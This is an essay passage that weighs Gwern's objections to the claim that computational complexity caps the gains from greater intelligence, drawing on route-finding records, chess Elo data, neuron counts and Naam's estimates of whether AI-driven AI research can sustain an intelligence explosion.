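Gwern considers each step of the argument from complexity questionable or false. The argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult, so any agent can solve only small cases, and a better agent only slightly larger ones. Those larger cases would bring only slightly larger rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

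For most tasks, the difficulty result applies to finding exact answers in the worst case, but people rarely need exact answers or worst-case guarantees. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Engineers can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can paint lines on the floor for it to follow.

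Mathematics is a good test, because finding a proof of a given maximum length is NP-complete in general. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that one recently took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If the solution is correct, a trained system solved a problem that was extremely hard for people, even though finding proofs is intractable in the worst case.

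Gwern next replies that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two agents whose running times grow at the same polynomial or exponential rate can differ enormously in speed, and Gwern thinks the faster one could solve problems several times as large. This works when running time grows polynomially, but when it grows exponentially, the sceptic is right that a much faster computer solves only slightly larger problems, as Garey and Johnson's figures showed. Gwern then has to rely on the other replies.

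The strongest of them is that small advantages can decide a competition. Chess programs face roughly exponential costs, but in Thompson and colleagues' data, ten times as much computing went with a gain of 242 Elo points. A player with that advantage scores about 80% against the other. Even their lower estimate of 93 points gives a score of 63%. Advantages also add up over many contests. Gwern calculates that if Komodo won each game against Carlsen with a probability of 94%, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. (The 94% is really an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win, but allowing for draws would make Komodo even less likely to lose a match.)

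However, when a task's difficulty comes from nature rather than an opponent, a slightly better answer may have only slightly better consequences. Someone who can forecast the weather half a day further ahead than a rival might make a fortune in trading, but the forecast still covers only an extra half day.

Gwern also notes that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's, and thinks each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before. Humans nevertheless came to dominate the planet. Machines could also have large effects through numbers alone. A brain emulation would be no better than a person at hard mathematical problems, but its owner could run as many copies as the hardware allowed.

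Naam has since replaced the chemistry analogy with measurements of AI research. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though Naam warns that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that running many AI agents at once makes them faster but adds much less to their ability to solve harder problems, as we would expect if the work required grew exponentially with difficulty. For example, if each step up in difficulty doubled the work, a million agents could manage only about 20 more steps than one.

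Noahpinion also describes a more favorable assessment of AI research by METR, which examined a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because it relies partly on Anthropic's private data. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.
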